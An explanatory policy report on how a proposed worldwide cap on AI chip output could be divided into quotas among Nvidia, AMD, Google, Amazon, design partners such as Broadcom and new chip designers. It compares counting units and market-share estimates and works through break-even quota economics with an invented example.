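# Dividing a Cap on AI Chip Output Among Nvidia, AMD, Cloud Companies and New Chip Designers

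## The proposed cap and the companies that design AI chips

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training and running AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) are the best-known examples. An output cap would set a binding limit on how many accelerators the world's factories may produce in a given period. Two groups of researchers have included such a cap in their plans for halting the most dangerous AI development. They reason that nobody can train the largest models without very large numbers of these chips. No government has adopted an output cap.

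Governments already limit where AI chips go. A US rule of January 2026, which the think tank CNAS (2026) criticised, limited exports of each chip to China to 50 percent of its total US sales. The more of a chip Nvidia sells at home, the more it may ship to China under such a rule, so total output can keep growing. An output cap also differs from the "compute cap" in the draft treaty *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap*, which restricts the AI systems people may build, not the number of chips.

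### How an accelerator gets made

Designing an accelerator and manufacturing it are mostly separate businesses. The designer works out the circuit and orders the chips from a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. For advanced chips, the foundry is usually TSMC of Taiwan, which has roughly 90 percent of the world's capacity to make them.

Every leading AI accelerator needs three inputs, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. The first is the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculating; a foundry cuts dozens of them from one 12-inch wafer. The second is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed the logic die data fast enough to keep it busy. The third is CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate), the packaging process TSMC uses to join the two. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon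 together used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies. AI chips compete with smartphone processors and other chips for advanced logic production, while CoWoS capacity and HBM go almost entirely to AI.

Very few companies make these inputs. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, count three makers of HBM (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) and one maker, ASML, of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. They conclude that inspectors could follow every new accelerator from the factory to its data centre, and that governments could stop production altogether if tracking failed. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, not legal or commercial obstacles. If they are right, governments could enforce a cap on total output, but they would still have to decide how to divide it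 among companies.

### Why a fixed total forces a choice about shares

AI chips have been scarce for years, but no one set quotas, and suppliers expanded when designers wanted more. Industry estimates collected by Epoch AI put CoWoS capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, roughly a fivefold rise in two years. That growth meant Nvidia, Google and a newcomer could all increase their output at once, even if none of them got everything it asked for.

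Under a binding cap, total output can't grow to make room for a new designer. Suppose the cap is ten million chips a year and the existing designers already use all of it. If a newcomer receives 5 percent of the total, it gets 500,000 chips, and the others must together give up 500,000. A designer's quota is its permitted share of the total. Governments could write quotas into law or sell them. They could also set only the total and let the foundry choose whose orders to fill, which would still divide the chips among designers, but without a public rule.

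Quotas would be worth money because a cap holds supply below demand. As an illustration, a chip might cost $10,000 to make and sell for $30,000 in an open market. Under a cap, buyers would compete for fewer chips and the price might rise to $38,000, while the cost of making one stayed the same. The additional $8,000 is scarcity rent, the margin that comes from the limit rather than from a better product. An annual quota of 500,000 chips would then be worth $4 billion a year in rent.

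The rule for dividing the cap determines who ends up with that money. Designers that receive free quotas can keep it, at least as long as their suppliers do not raise prices. An auction would move much of it to governments. If the foundry decides which designers to supply, it can collect part of the money by charging more for wafers and packaging. A company that puts its chips into its own data centres has no sale price to raise, so its gain is less visible. It has chips that its competitors must buy at high prices or do without.

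### The kinds of designer

Nvidia and AMD are chip sellers. They design accelerators mainly for other companies' data centres and build up stock ahead of sales. In January 2026, Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory across all its product lines, valued at manufacturing cost. A limit on units restricts a chip seller's business, and only a higher margin per chip can offset this.

Google and Amazon are among the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, hyperscalers and other large cloud companies together own most of the world's AI computing power. Google designs the TPU, and Amazon designs the Trainium and Inferentia lines, in both cases at first for their own use. Google had more AI computing capacity than any other company at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI attributes that lead to Google's TPUs.

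Microsoft and Meta also design accelerators, but they are important customers of the chip sellers too. According to estimates used by Epoch AI (2026), these two companies account for most sales of AMD's Instinct GPUs. A cap would therefore affect a hyperscaler through both the quota for its own designs and the price and supply of the chips it buys from other companies.

The distinction between companies that sell chips and companies that use their own is also becoming less clear. In April 2026 Epoch AI noted that Broadcom, which helps Google develop the TPU, planned to sell TPUs to outside customers such as the AI developer Anthropic. A rule that treated the two groups differently would need a way to classify a chip that is both sold and used in-house.

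Some AI developers, most prominently OpenAI, have begun to commission their own chips. OpenAI needs a lot of computing power but has no long record as a chip designer, so a quota based on past output would give it little, however large its orders for coming years. Start-ups that design accelerators for sale have the same problem and less money to solve it. There is also little data on them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers the largest designers, which account for the large majority of AI computing capacity, so a regulator that relied on such figures would have no record of past output for most small firms.

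China has its own AI chip designers, and Epoch AI tracks two of them, Huawei and Cambricon. Epoch AI assigns all of Huawei's Ascend accelerators to Chinese customers because it found no evidence of significant sales abroad. A worldwide cap is hard to imagine without Beijing's consent, so diplomats would probably negotiate Huawei's share before any regulator calculated it.

### Design partners

Many custom chips involve a second company that helps turn the customer's design into something a foundry can manufacture. Epoch AI documents Google's and Amazon's partners. For the other customers' partners, the table relies on *Chip Design*, an unsigned online guide from The Machine Behind AI and a much weaker source.

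| Company whose chip it is | Chip | Design partner |
|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU | Broadcom |
| Amazon | Trainium | Marvell, Alchip |
| Microsoft | Maia | Marvell |
| Meta | MTIA | Broadcom |
| OpenAI | custom chip | Broadcom |
| ByteDance | custom chip | Broadcom |

Google and Amazon have their chips manufactured through outside partners, which matters for a cap. If the law gave each quota to the company that orders the chips from the foundry, Broadcom could hold the allowances of several competing customers and have some freedom to shift output among them. Epoch AI instead attributes the chips to Google and Amazon, since they design the chips and run them in their own data centres. A quota law could do the same, but it would have to say so explicitly.

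### What the cap proposals decide

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements and found production caps in only two. One of the two, which Koopmanschap co-wrote, is *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025). It proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a collection of controls meant to stop AI training above a set amount of computation. Authorities would first define a high-performance AI chip, for instance by memory bandwidth or score on a standard benchmark. Countries or blocs would then allocate production quotas to their domestic manufacturers and coordinate the totals through an international agreement or an alliance of chip producers. Manufacturers would need a licence and could lose it for exceeding their quota. They would record every batch of wafers in a tamper-proof ledger, which inspectors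 would check against factory output.

Al Ramiah and colleagues draw their precedents from other industries. OPEC coordinates how much oil its members pump. The US Drug Enforcement Administration sets yearly production quotas for controlled drugs based on projected legitimate use, and the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933 used subsidies and penalties to make American farmers grow less. Oil states and farmers sell what they produce, but with AI accelerators, one company designs and sells the chip and another manufactures it, often in a different country.

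The term "domestic manufacturers" is therefore hard to apply. Nvidia is an American company, but TSMC makes most of its chips in Taiwan, with memory that may come from South Korea. Under a literal reading of the rule, Taiwan would give TSMC a quota and Nvidia would get none. If Washington also gave Nvidia a quota as an American producer, two governments would be counting the same chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues give no rule for dividing a manufacturer's quota among the designers whose chips it makes, and no formula for dividing the cap among countries.

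The other proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is a complete draft treaty written at the US-based Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its main measures are training limits and chip monitoring. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators would have to be in a declared facility, and inspectors would track new chips from fabrication to installation. Chip production could continue except at plants where tracking proved impossible.

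The seventh paragraph of the relevant article in the November 2025 draft allows the treaty's Executive Council to "impose limits on total annual production of AI chips", so Koopmanschap and Barten were right to include it. This is a power to impose a cap later, whereas Al Ramiah and colleagues make quotas a standing part of their scheme. The draft is easy to misread on this point because its notes explain that chip production may continue so that the world can benefit from it, and they discuss a complete shutdown only as an alternative. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) also presents the article as one about monitoring, and an earlier version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains no limit on the quantity produced.

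Scher and colleagues intend such a limit to leave room for replacing ageing chips and for a modest expansion, which gives some idea of the total but not of how it would be divided. Replacement could mean that each designer supplies successors to its own retired chips, which would favour Nvidia, or that each data centre owner receives an allowance to use on any chip it likes. The draft does not specify which. The Council would at first consist of the United States and China and decide unanimously, so Taiwan, home to TSMC, and South Korea, home to two of the three HBM makers, would have no vote on the total. The exact definition of an AI chip is also left to an annex. The notes on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies site suggest identifying today's AI chips by their large HBM capacity and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, among other features. If the definition relied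 heavily on HBM capacity, a start-up whose chips did not use HBM might escape the cap entirely.

Such gaps are understandable, given that Scher and colleagues write that the political will is missing and MIRI does not expect governments to go straight to the full agreement. The draft also restricts research into more powerful or more efficient AI chips, which would affect designers as much as any quota. Its notes treat that work as banned. Established designers could keep producing their existing models up to the Council's limit, but a start-up could not lawfully develop a better chip to win customers, whatever quota it held.

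## What a quota would count, and each designer's share of it

Neither cap proposal specifies what a quota would count. A simple count of chips would treat them all alike, though some do far more computing than others. Epoch AI compares chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second (calculations on numbers stored in eight binary digits, a precision now common in AI) by that of Nvidia's H100. Google's TPU v7 is about 2.3 H100-equivalents. A quota of 100,000 chips would therefore let Google have 100,000 TPU v7s made, equal to about 230,000 H100s, while a quota of 100,000 H100-equivalents would allow only about 43,000 TPU v7s.

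The choice of unit also affects each designer's share. If governments let every designer keep its 2025 share, they would still have to choose a unit to measure it in, and Nvidia's share could be anywhere from under half to nearly four-fifths depending on that choice.

### Shares in 2025

The first three columns below show each designer's share of the five designers' combined total for January to September 2025, the latest period for which the January 2026 release of Epoch AI's sales data is complete for all five. The Amazon figures use the lower estimates that Epoch AI adopted in March 2026. The last two columns cover all of 2025 and come from Epoch AI's estimates of component use. Those estimates leave out Huawei, so the columns show shares of the four American designers' total. Amazon's CoWoS figure is what remains after subtracting the other three designers' shares.

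| Designer | Chips | H100-equivalents | Sales value | CoWoS capacity | HBM, by value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 47% | 65% | 79% | 67% | 77% |
| Google | 30% | 20% | 7% | 15% | 9% |
| Amazon | 11% | 5% | 2% | 8% | 7% |
| AMD | 4% | 5% | 4% | 10% | 8% |
| Huawei | 9% | 4% | 9% | no data | no data |

Some columns do not add up to exactly 100 because of rounding. The missing Huawei figures matter little for the comparison, since leaving Huawei out would raise Nvidia's share of H100-equivalents from 65 to 68 percent. The missing last quarter does not change much either. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia at 65.5 percent of H100-equivalents in October to December 2025, almost the same as in the nine months before.

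Google's position depends more on the unit than any other designer's does. Google is a clear second by number of chips and by computing capacity, but Huawei ranks above it by sales value. Governments that wanted to favour Google or Nvidia could do much of that through the law's definitions.

### How reliable the estimates are

Designers rarely publish the number of chips they sell, so Epoch AI mostly estimates it from revenue. For Nvidia, it splits the company's reported revenue from AI computing products among chip models, using the company's comments to investors, and divides each part by an estimated price. Estimating the number of Google's chips takes more steps. Epoch AI starts with Broadcom's AI revenue, subtracts networking equipment and other customers' chips, and divides the rest by the price Google probably pays. It estimates that price from Broadcom's production costs and profit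 margin. A TPU v6e, for example, costs Broadcom an estimated $1,600 to $1,900 to make and Google about $4,100 to buy.

Most of the resulting ranges extend from the central estimate by a factor of roughly 1.5 in either direction. Epoch AI has the most confidence in its Nvidia figures and the least in those for Amazon. According to its changelog, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed how many it had deployed. The old estimate would have given Amazon about 19 percent of the chips in the table instead of 11 percent. A January 2026 revision to the TPU estimates raised the number of TPUs by only 5 percent but their computing capacity by 36 percent, because Epoch AI concluded that Google had moved to newer models faster than previously assumed.

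The Huawei figures are also open to political dispute. Epoch AI, drawing mainly on the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that Huawei shipped about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025. The US Commerce Department put the number at 200,000, possibly because it counted only chips made entirely within China. Using the department's figure would reduce Huawei's share of chips from 9 percent to about 2 percent. American and Chinese negotiators could therefore disagree by a factor of four about Huawei's shipments before they discussed any rule.

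A regulator with access to factory records could replace most of these estimates with actual counts. It would also have to decide whether to count chips made or chips sold. An output cap limits production, but the first three columns show sales, and the difference was large in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that US export restrictions left Nvidia unable to sell 600,000 to 700,000 H20s, a chip it had designed for China. Reuters reported that Nvidia also had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of the year. Adding the chips from both groups that Nvidia probably completed between January and September would raise its share of the chip count from 47 to roughly 54 percent, before any similar correction for AMD.

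Epoch AI leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's custom chips, Intel's Gaudi line and chips from start-ups such as Cerebras and SambaNova, which it believes together make up less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. It does have data on the Chinese designer Cambricon, which sold about 110,000 of its main AI chip in 2025. That was around 1 percent of all accelerators sold that year but only about 0.2 percent of the H100-equivalents.

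### Counting chips

Under a chip count, each chip would use one unit of quota, whatever its capacity. This is practical because inspectors can check the count without knowing how fast a chip runs, but it favours companies that make many small chips. In the first nine months of 2025, the average Nvidia accelerator had the capacity of 1.8 H100s, compared with 1.5 for AMD, 0.9 for Google, and about 0.7 for Amazon and Huawei.

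The obvious response to a chip count is to make every chip larger. Nvidia sold about 530,000 H20s in those nine months. They made up 16 percent of its chips but little more than 1 percent of its computing capacity. Under a chip count, each H20 would take up a place in the quota that Nvidia could use for a B200, which has about 17 times the capacity. Small, cheap chips for running finished models would probably disappear first, even though they add least to the computing power the cap is meant to limit.

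Google would gain even more from such a switch. If Nvidia and Google received quotas equal to the number of chips they sold in January to September 2025, and filled them entirely with their most powerful models of that year, Nvidia's output would rise from 6.0 million to 8.3 million H100-equivalents and Google's from 1.9 million to 4.8 million. Nvidia actually added about 3.2 times as much computing capacity as Google in 2025, but in this example it would add only 1.7 times as much. The cap on the number of chips would also let the two companies' combined capacity grow by two-thirds without either making more chips.

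Designers are already moving towards larger chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65 percent more than in the previous quarter, while their total computing capacity doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. That is about 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip. A quota that counts chips would give companies another reason to speed up a change that suits them anyway.

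The law would also need to define what counts as one chip. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators contain two large pieces of silicon in one package. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs, counting each piece separately. The usual definition, which Epoch AI uses, counts each package as one chip and gives 3 million. If quotas were based on past output, Nvidia would want the regulator to count pieces when setting its quota and packages when counting new chips against it.

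### Counting H100-equivalents

If a quota counts H100-equivalents instead of chips, a company can't get around the limit by combining two chips into one. The unit also fits the purpose of a cap better, because training a large model takes a certain number of operations, however many chips perform them. Nvidia's share is 18 percentage points higher than under a chip count, AMD's is slightly higher, and the other designers' shares are lower.

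Its weakness is that it rates a chip on one kind of arithmetic. Epoch AI chose 8-bit operations because AI companies now use them widely to train and run models. It points out that other choices usually give similar rankings, because a chip can usually perform twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long. But that pattern comes from how engineers build chips today, and a quota would give them a reason to change it. A designer could limit a chip's 8-bit speed and devote the silicon to 4-bit arithmetic, so that the chip used little quota. Regulators could respond by multiplying operations per second by the length of the numbers, a measure known as total processing performance, and taking the highest result across all formats. They would then have to test every new format designers introduced.

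US export controls offer some evidence on how quickly designers adapt. When Washington restricted sales of advanced chips to China, Nvidia designed the H800 to comply. Epoch AI counts the H800 as one H100-equivalent, which means its peak 8-bit speed was the same as the H100's. The US government banned its sale to China in October 2023. Nvidia then brought out the H20, which had only 15 percent of an H100's peak speed, and sold it for about $12,000, nearly half the price of an H100. Chinese buyers had few alternatives, which explains some of that price. But the price also suggests that a chip can be worth much more to its users than its peak speed implies, and that designers facing a limit on peak speed could still make their chips much more valuable in other ways.

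Peak speed is also becoming a poorer guide to what data centres can do. Epoch AI found that over one year, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times. A cap in H100-equivalents would directly limit only 8-bit computing capacity. Designers who find ways to get more work out of each operation would benefit, and their rivals could not keep up by making more chips.

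### Counting wafers, packaging or memory

Governments could instead limit one of the inputs, which come from only a few factories. But Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* explains that two accelerators can need very different amounts of memory, packaging and advanced silicon, so the ranking of designers depends on which input is counted.

#### Logic wafers

Epoch AI estimates that factories produced about 3.8 million of the most advanced wafers, those of the 3- and 5-nanometre generations, in 2025. Nvidia used 7.4 percent of them. Apple probably used more 3-nanometre wafers than the four American designers together. A cap on all advanced wafers would therefore fall mostly on phones and other products. If the cap covered only wafers used for accelerators, Nvidia would have roughly three-quarters of the four companies' total.

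A wafer quota rewards designers that waste little silicon. To calculate how many wafers a designer needs, Epoch AI divides the designer's chip output by the number of chips that fit on a wafer, after allowing for those that fail in manufacturing or packaging. If a wafer has room for 60 chips and 60 percent of them work, it yields 36 usable chips. Raising the success rate to 80 percent yields 48, so the designer gets a third more chips from the same quota. Large chips, which a quota on the number of chips would encourage, fail more often, so a wafer quota discourages them.

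Designers could also move to the newer 3-nanometre process, which fits more circuitry onto each wafer. Epoch AI estimates that a 3-nanometre wafer costs about $20,000 and a 5-nanometre wafer $17,500, a small difference if quotas are scarce. Google's TPU v7 and AMD's MI350 already use the 3-nanometre process, while Epoch AI lists Nvidia's Blackwell chips under the 5-nanometre generation. Nvidia would have more room to improve, but it would have to redesign more of its products. The limit would not cover Cambricon, because the Chinese foundry SMIC makes Cambricon's main chip on an older process, roughly equivalent to 7 nanometres.

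#### CoWoS capacity

A limit on CoWoS would hardly affect phones or other products. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used about 377,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, Google 81,000 and AMD 55,000. The number of wafers each company needs depends on the area of its packages, each of which must hold a processor and the memory stacks around it.

AMD's share is much larger in this column than in the first three, at 10 percent of the four companies' total. Some of the difference comes from Epoch AI's method. The component figures include chips that Nvidia and AMD made but had not sold, and AMD had a weak year for sales. Epoch AI has no comparable inventory figures for Google and Amazon, so it probably understates their use. The gap between AMD's 4 percent of chips and 10 percent of packaging therefore does not reliably measure what AMD would gain.

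Under a CoWoS quota, designers would try to fit more computing into the same area, for instance with taller memory stacks. They could also use another company's packaging process, which a law that named CoWoS would not cover. A law covering all advanced packaging would need a technical definition that still applied as the processes changed.

#### High-bandwidth memory

A memory quota would probably count gigabytes, although Epoch AI measures HBM by value. Nvidia's share of the world's HBM rose from 46 percent in 2024 to 69 percent in 2025. (The table shows 77 percent because it counts only the four designers.) The share rose mainly because Nvidia's products changed. A B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, compared with 80 for an H100.

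Nvidia's two main Blackwell chips show how quotas in different units can give designers opposite incentives. In Epoch AI's data, the B200 and B300 have the same peak 8-bit speed, but the B200 has 192 gigabytes of HBM and the B300 has 288, so two B300s need as much as three B200s. Under a memory quota, Nvidia could get 50 percent more total peak speed by going back to the B200. Under a quota in H100-equivalents, the B300's extra memory would not count against the quota, so Nvidia would have an incentive to add more.

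Memory is also easy to store. US controls on HBM sales to China took effect at the end of December 2024, and Chinese companies bought heavily just before then. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung exported about 7 million HBM stacks to China that month. If governments announced an HBM cap a year in advance, designers with plenty of cash could stockpile memory before it began. Nvidia would be better placed to do this than a start-up.

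The scarcest input can also change within a year. CoWoS capacity was almost fully used in early 2025, but TSMC expanded it quickly, and the four American designers needed only 84 percent of it in the last quarter. By then they were using 97 percent of the world's HBM. A limit on packaging set at the start of 2025 might have had little effect by the end of the year because memory had become the tighter constraint.

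### Counting sales value

Counting money has the advantage that companies already report it to investors and tax authorities. By sales value, Nvidia had 79 percent of the five designers' total, its highest share in the table, and Google only 7 percent. Profit margins explain much of the gap. The price of an H100, about $25,000, includes Nvidia's profit, while Epoch AI values a custom chip at what its designer pays suppliers, with no margin for the designer. Amazon pays about $4,000 for a Trainium2, which has two-thirds of an H100's peak speed.

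Huawei's 9 percent has a similar explanation. Epoch AI puts the price of Huawei's Ascend 910C at $20,000, and the chip provides less than 0.8 of an H100-equivalent. A TPU v6e provides over 0.9 for about $4,000. Chinese buyers pay more because they can't freely buy the alternatives, so a quota based on sales value would give Huawei a larger share because of American export controls.

Valuing all chips at production cost would remove much of this distortion, but Nvidia would still lead. Nvidia accounted for about 86 percent of the four American designers' sales value from January to September. Epoch AI estimates that it accounted for 77 percent of their spending on components in the last quarter of 2025.

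A limit on sales value would also be easy to manipulate. A chip seller could charge less for accelerators and more for the networking equipment and servers that go with them. Nvidia already sells complete racks that contain 72 GPUs and a lot of other equipment. Amazon, whose own subsidiary designs its chips, could choose which costs to record as part of the chip.

The larger problem is that scarcity raises prices. In the earlier illustration, a cap raised the price of a chip from $30,000 to $38,000. A seller with a quota fixed in dollars could then sell 21 percent fewer chips, which would raise the price again. The limit would keep tightening without any government deciding to tighten it. Sales value is therefore a poor unit for a cap, even though most headlines about market share are based on it.

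### Why Nvidia's share can be 60, 90 or 95 percent

Those headlines often put Nvidia's share much higher than 65 percent. Peddie reports in *AI processor sales are moving all the needles* that one firm holds 95 percent of the market among 108 AI processor companies, but he does not define the market. Epoch AI says that Nvidia's chips provide "over 60%" of total computing power. Both figures can be right, because one measures market share and the other measures computing power.

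Epoch AI's figure includes Google's and Amazon's custom chips. A count of accelerator sales might leave those out, since the two companies used the chips themselves in 2025. Among the remaining three designers, Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, Nvidia has 87 percent by value. A count of data-centre GPUs alone would also exclude Huawei's Ascend chips, leaving AMD as Nvidia's only large competitor. Nvidia's share would then be 96 percent by value and 91 percent by number of chips.

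The broad measure is the right one for a cap on all accelerators. The narrower ones would matter if a law covered only chips offered for sale. Nvidia would then hold nearly nine-tenths of the capped total, and Google and Amazon could keep expanding outside the cap. Companies lobbying over the law could each cite an accurate figure that supported their own case.

### Who holds the quota for a custom chip

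The table credits TPUs to Google, but TSMC's customer for them is Broadcom. According to Epoch AI, Google designs the chip's overall architecture. Broadcom does the physical design, manages the supply chain and places the orders, and Google then buys the finished TPUs. JP Morgan counts the packaging under Broadcom and estimates 96,000 CoWoS wafers for 2025, compared with Epoch AI's 81,000 for Google. Some of the difference may come from Broadcom's work for other customers, such as Meta.

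If design partners held the quotas, Broadcom would take over Google's 30 percent of chips and 20 percent of H100-equivalents, and would add the chips it makes for others. In 2025 the addition would have been small, since Google provided about 90 percent of Broadcom's revenue from custom accelerators. By JP Morgan's figure, Broadcom would have about 17 percent of the four companies' CoWoS use, compared with Google's 15 percent. Meta's chips would add more to Broadcom's share under a chip count than under H100-equivalents, because most of those Meta has deployed so far have only a small fraction of an H100's capacity. Amazon's share would pass to Marvell and Alchip, but no public figures show how to divide it between them. The figures for Nvidia, AMD and Huawei would hardly change.

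The choice has become more important since then, because a single Broadcom quota would now cover four competing AI companies. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* describes growing shipments of TPUs for Google and Anthropic, and of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta. Production shipments of OpenAI's first chip began only in the quarter that CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* covers.

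The better rule is to give the quota to the company that owns the design and decides who may buy the chip, which for TPUs means Google. If Broadcom held the quota, Google would lose it by switching to another design partner, so Broadcom could charge Google more. Broadcom's gross margin on TPUs is already around 60 percent. The argument for giving Broadcom the quota is that it would be easier to administer, because inspectors at TSMC would see Broadcom's name on the orders. But the law could require design partners to state whose chip each order is for. The law would also have to specify which part of the design work determines who holds the quota, since Google and Broadcom each do some of it.

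TPUs sold to outside companies remain a difficult case. Under a design-owner rule, each TPU that Anthropic bought would use up part of Google's quota, so Google would have to choose between supplying a competitor and expanding its own data centres. Anthropic would be safer with its own quota, but it does not own the design, and a law that gave quotas to buyers would divide the cap among AI companies instead of chip designers.

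## What a quota is worth to a chip seller and to a company that uses its own chips

A chip seller such as Nvidia can profit from a cap even with a quota well below its normal output, if the higher margin per chip outweighs the lost sales. Google uses its own chips, so a cap also forces it to run its data centres with fewer chips or pay more for the ones it buys. It therefore needs a larger quota than Nvidia, relative to its output, to profit from a cap.

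### The seller's test

Suppose a seller would make x chips a year without a cap and receives a quota of q chips under one. Each chip costs c to make. The price is P0 without the cap and P1 with it. The seller earns x(P0 − c) without the cap and q(P1 − c) with it, so the cap pays if:

q(P1 − c) > x(P0 − c)

The break-even quota is the smallest quota that leaves the seller no worse off. It is the value of q that makes the two sides equal:

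break-even quota = x(P0 − c) / (P1 − c)

In the earlier illustration, a cap raised the margin on a chip from $20,000 to $28,000. The seller would earn as much as it would without the cap if it could make 71 percent of the chips it would otherwise have made, so it would gain from a quota of 80 percent and lose from one of 60 percent.

The test leaves out research, software and most salaries. A designer pays the same amount for them whether it makes one million chips or two, so they lower its profit equally on both sides of the test. The number x is the output a designer would have had without the cap in the years the cap covers. For a fast-growing company, that can be far more than last year's output.

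### An invented market

The numbers in this example are invented, and all the chips are identical. Without a cap, designers sell 100 units a year at a price of 30, and each unit costs 10 to make. Nvidia makes 60 units, Google 20, AMD 10 and other designers 10. Governments then cap total output at 60 units, and the price rises to 50. The margin on each unit doubles from 20 to 40, so every seller can earn the same profit as it would without the cap by selling half as many units.

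| Seller | Output without a cap | Profit without a cap | Break-even quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 60 | 1,200 | 30 |
| AMD | 10 | 200 | 5 |
| Others | 10 | 200 | 5 |
| AMD, if it would have grown to 20 units | 20 | 400 | 10 |

The last row assumes that AMD would have doubled its output at the old price. In that case, AMD needs 10 units to break even, which is as many as it made before, even though the total is 40 percent smaller.

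Fewer chips can mean more profit, but Nvidia risks losing profit if it cuts output alone, because competitors could make up the difference. In the example, if Nvidia cut its output from 60 units to 50 and nobody else made more, the price would rise to 35 and Nvidia's profit would rise from 1,200 to 1,250. But other designers would want to sell the missing ten units. If they did, the price would return to 30 and Nvidia's profit would fall to 1,000. A cap stops competitors from replacing those units, and Nvidia could not lawfully arrange that with them itself.

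Nvidia's conduct suggests that it would rather sell more chips than restrict output to raise prices. Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* reports that Nvidia forecast 70 percent revenue growth in fiscal 2028, roughly calendar 2027, and Nvidia said that limited supply was holding the figure down. Competition alone could explain this, since a company that left demand unmet would lose customers to TPUs. Nvidia's conduct could also mean that extra chips do little to lower the price. In that case, a cap would raise the price less than the example assumes, and break-even quotas would be higher.

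### A company that uses its own chips

Suppose that without a cap Google would use 25 units a year in its data centres, making 20 and buying 5. With the cap, the price is 50 and Google uses only 15. Its demand is linear, so each increase of 1 in the price reduces its use by the same amount.

We can treat Google as two businesses, one that makes chips and one that buys them at the market price. The buying business pays 20 more for each of the 15 units it still buys, a loss of 300. It also no longer buys 10 units that cost 30 each and were worth between 30 and 50 to it, so it loses an average benefit of 10 on each, or 100 in all. As a user of chips, Google is 400 worse off.

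The chip business earned 400 without the cap (20 units at a margin of 20). With a quota of 12 units it earns 480 (12 units at a margin of 40), a gain of 80, but Google as a whole loses 320. The chip business's profit would not show up in Google's accounts, because Google does not charge itself the market price. Google still benefits, because each chip it makes for 10 saves it from buying one for 50.

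To break even, Google's chip business has to earn its original 400 plus the 400 that Google loses as a user. At a margin of 40 per unit, that takes 20 units. Google therefore needs a quota equal to its entire output before the cap, while Nvidia needs only half of its own. Google would use 15 of the 20 units and have to sell the other 5 to other companies, although it was a net buyer before.

A company that uses chips but makes none does worse still. Suppose it used 15 units without the cap and its use falls to 9, the same proportional drop as Google's. It loses 240. A quota of 6 units would compensate it, but any rule based on output would give it no quota.

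Each designer's break-even quota also depends on the size of the cap, as the next table shows. The table uses the same invented market and assumes that the price rises by 0.5 for each unit the cap removes.

| Cap | Price | Nvidia | Google | AMD | Others | Total needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40 | 40 | 20.8 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 74.2 |
| 60 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 60 |
| 40 | 60 | 24 | 18.5 | 4 | 4 | 50.5 |
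| 20 | 70 | 20 | 16.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 43.3 |

Under a cap of 80 units, governments could give every designer enough quota to break even and have almost six units left over. Under a cap of 60, the break-even quotas use up the entire total. Under a cap of 40, the designers could not all break even, because that would take 50.5 units. Under a cap of 20, Nvidia alone would need every chip to break even. A different demand curve would move these thresholds, but as long as there is a limit to the price buyers will pay, a low enough cap leaves designers as a group worse off.

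### How much the hyperscalers buy

In the example, Google buys a fifth of the chips it uses, which is close to the real proportion at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, almost 4 million of them in TPUs. The other hyperscalers had acquired most of their computing capacity from Nvidia.

| Company | AI computing capacity, end of 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | Own chips | Bought chips | Share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, 2025 |
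|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 | almost four-fifths | Nvidia | 9% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 | few, not counted | mostly Nvidia, some AMD | 21% |
| Amazon | about 2.5 | just under half | Nvidia | 9% |
| Meta | about 2.3 | few, not counted | Nvidia and AMD | 13% |

The totals for Microsoft and Amazon come from a summary of Epoch AI's estimates on longform.social. The summary splits Amazon's capacity about equally between Trainium and AMD chips, but "AMD" must be a mistake for "Nvidia", since Epoch AI knows of no major purchases of AMD's AI chips by Amazon. The revenue shares are also Epoch AI's estimates. They are approximate because Epoch AI adjusted analysts' figures for 2024 to fit Nvidia's statements and the companies' investment spending. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft and Meta produce far fewer chips of their own than Google and Amazon do.

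Microsoft and Meta are therefore close to the example company that uses chips but makes none. They would pay any price increase on nearly every chip they install. Amazon is in between, and it plans to keep buying. According to Financial News (2026), its cloud business will add 2 million Nvidia GPUs in 2027 and 2028, on top of 1 million it had already planned to install.

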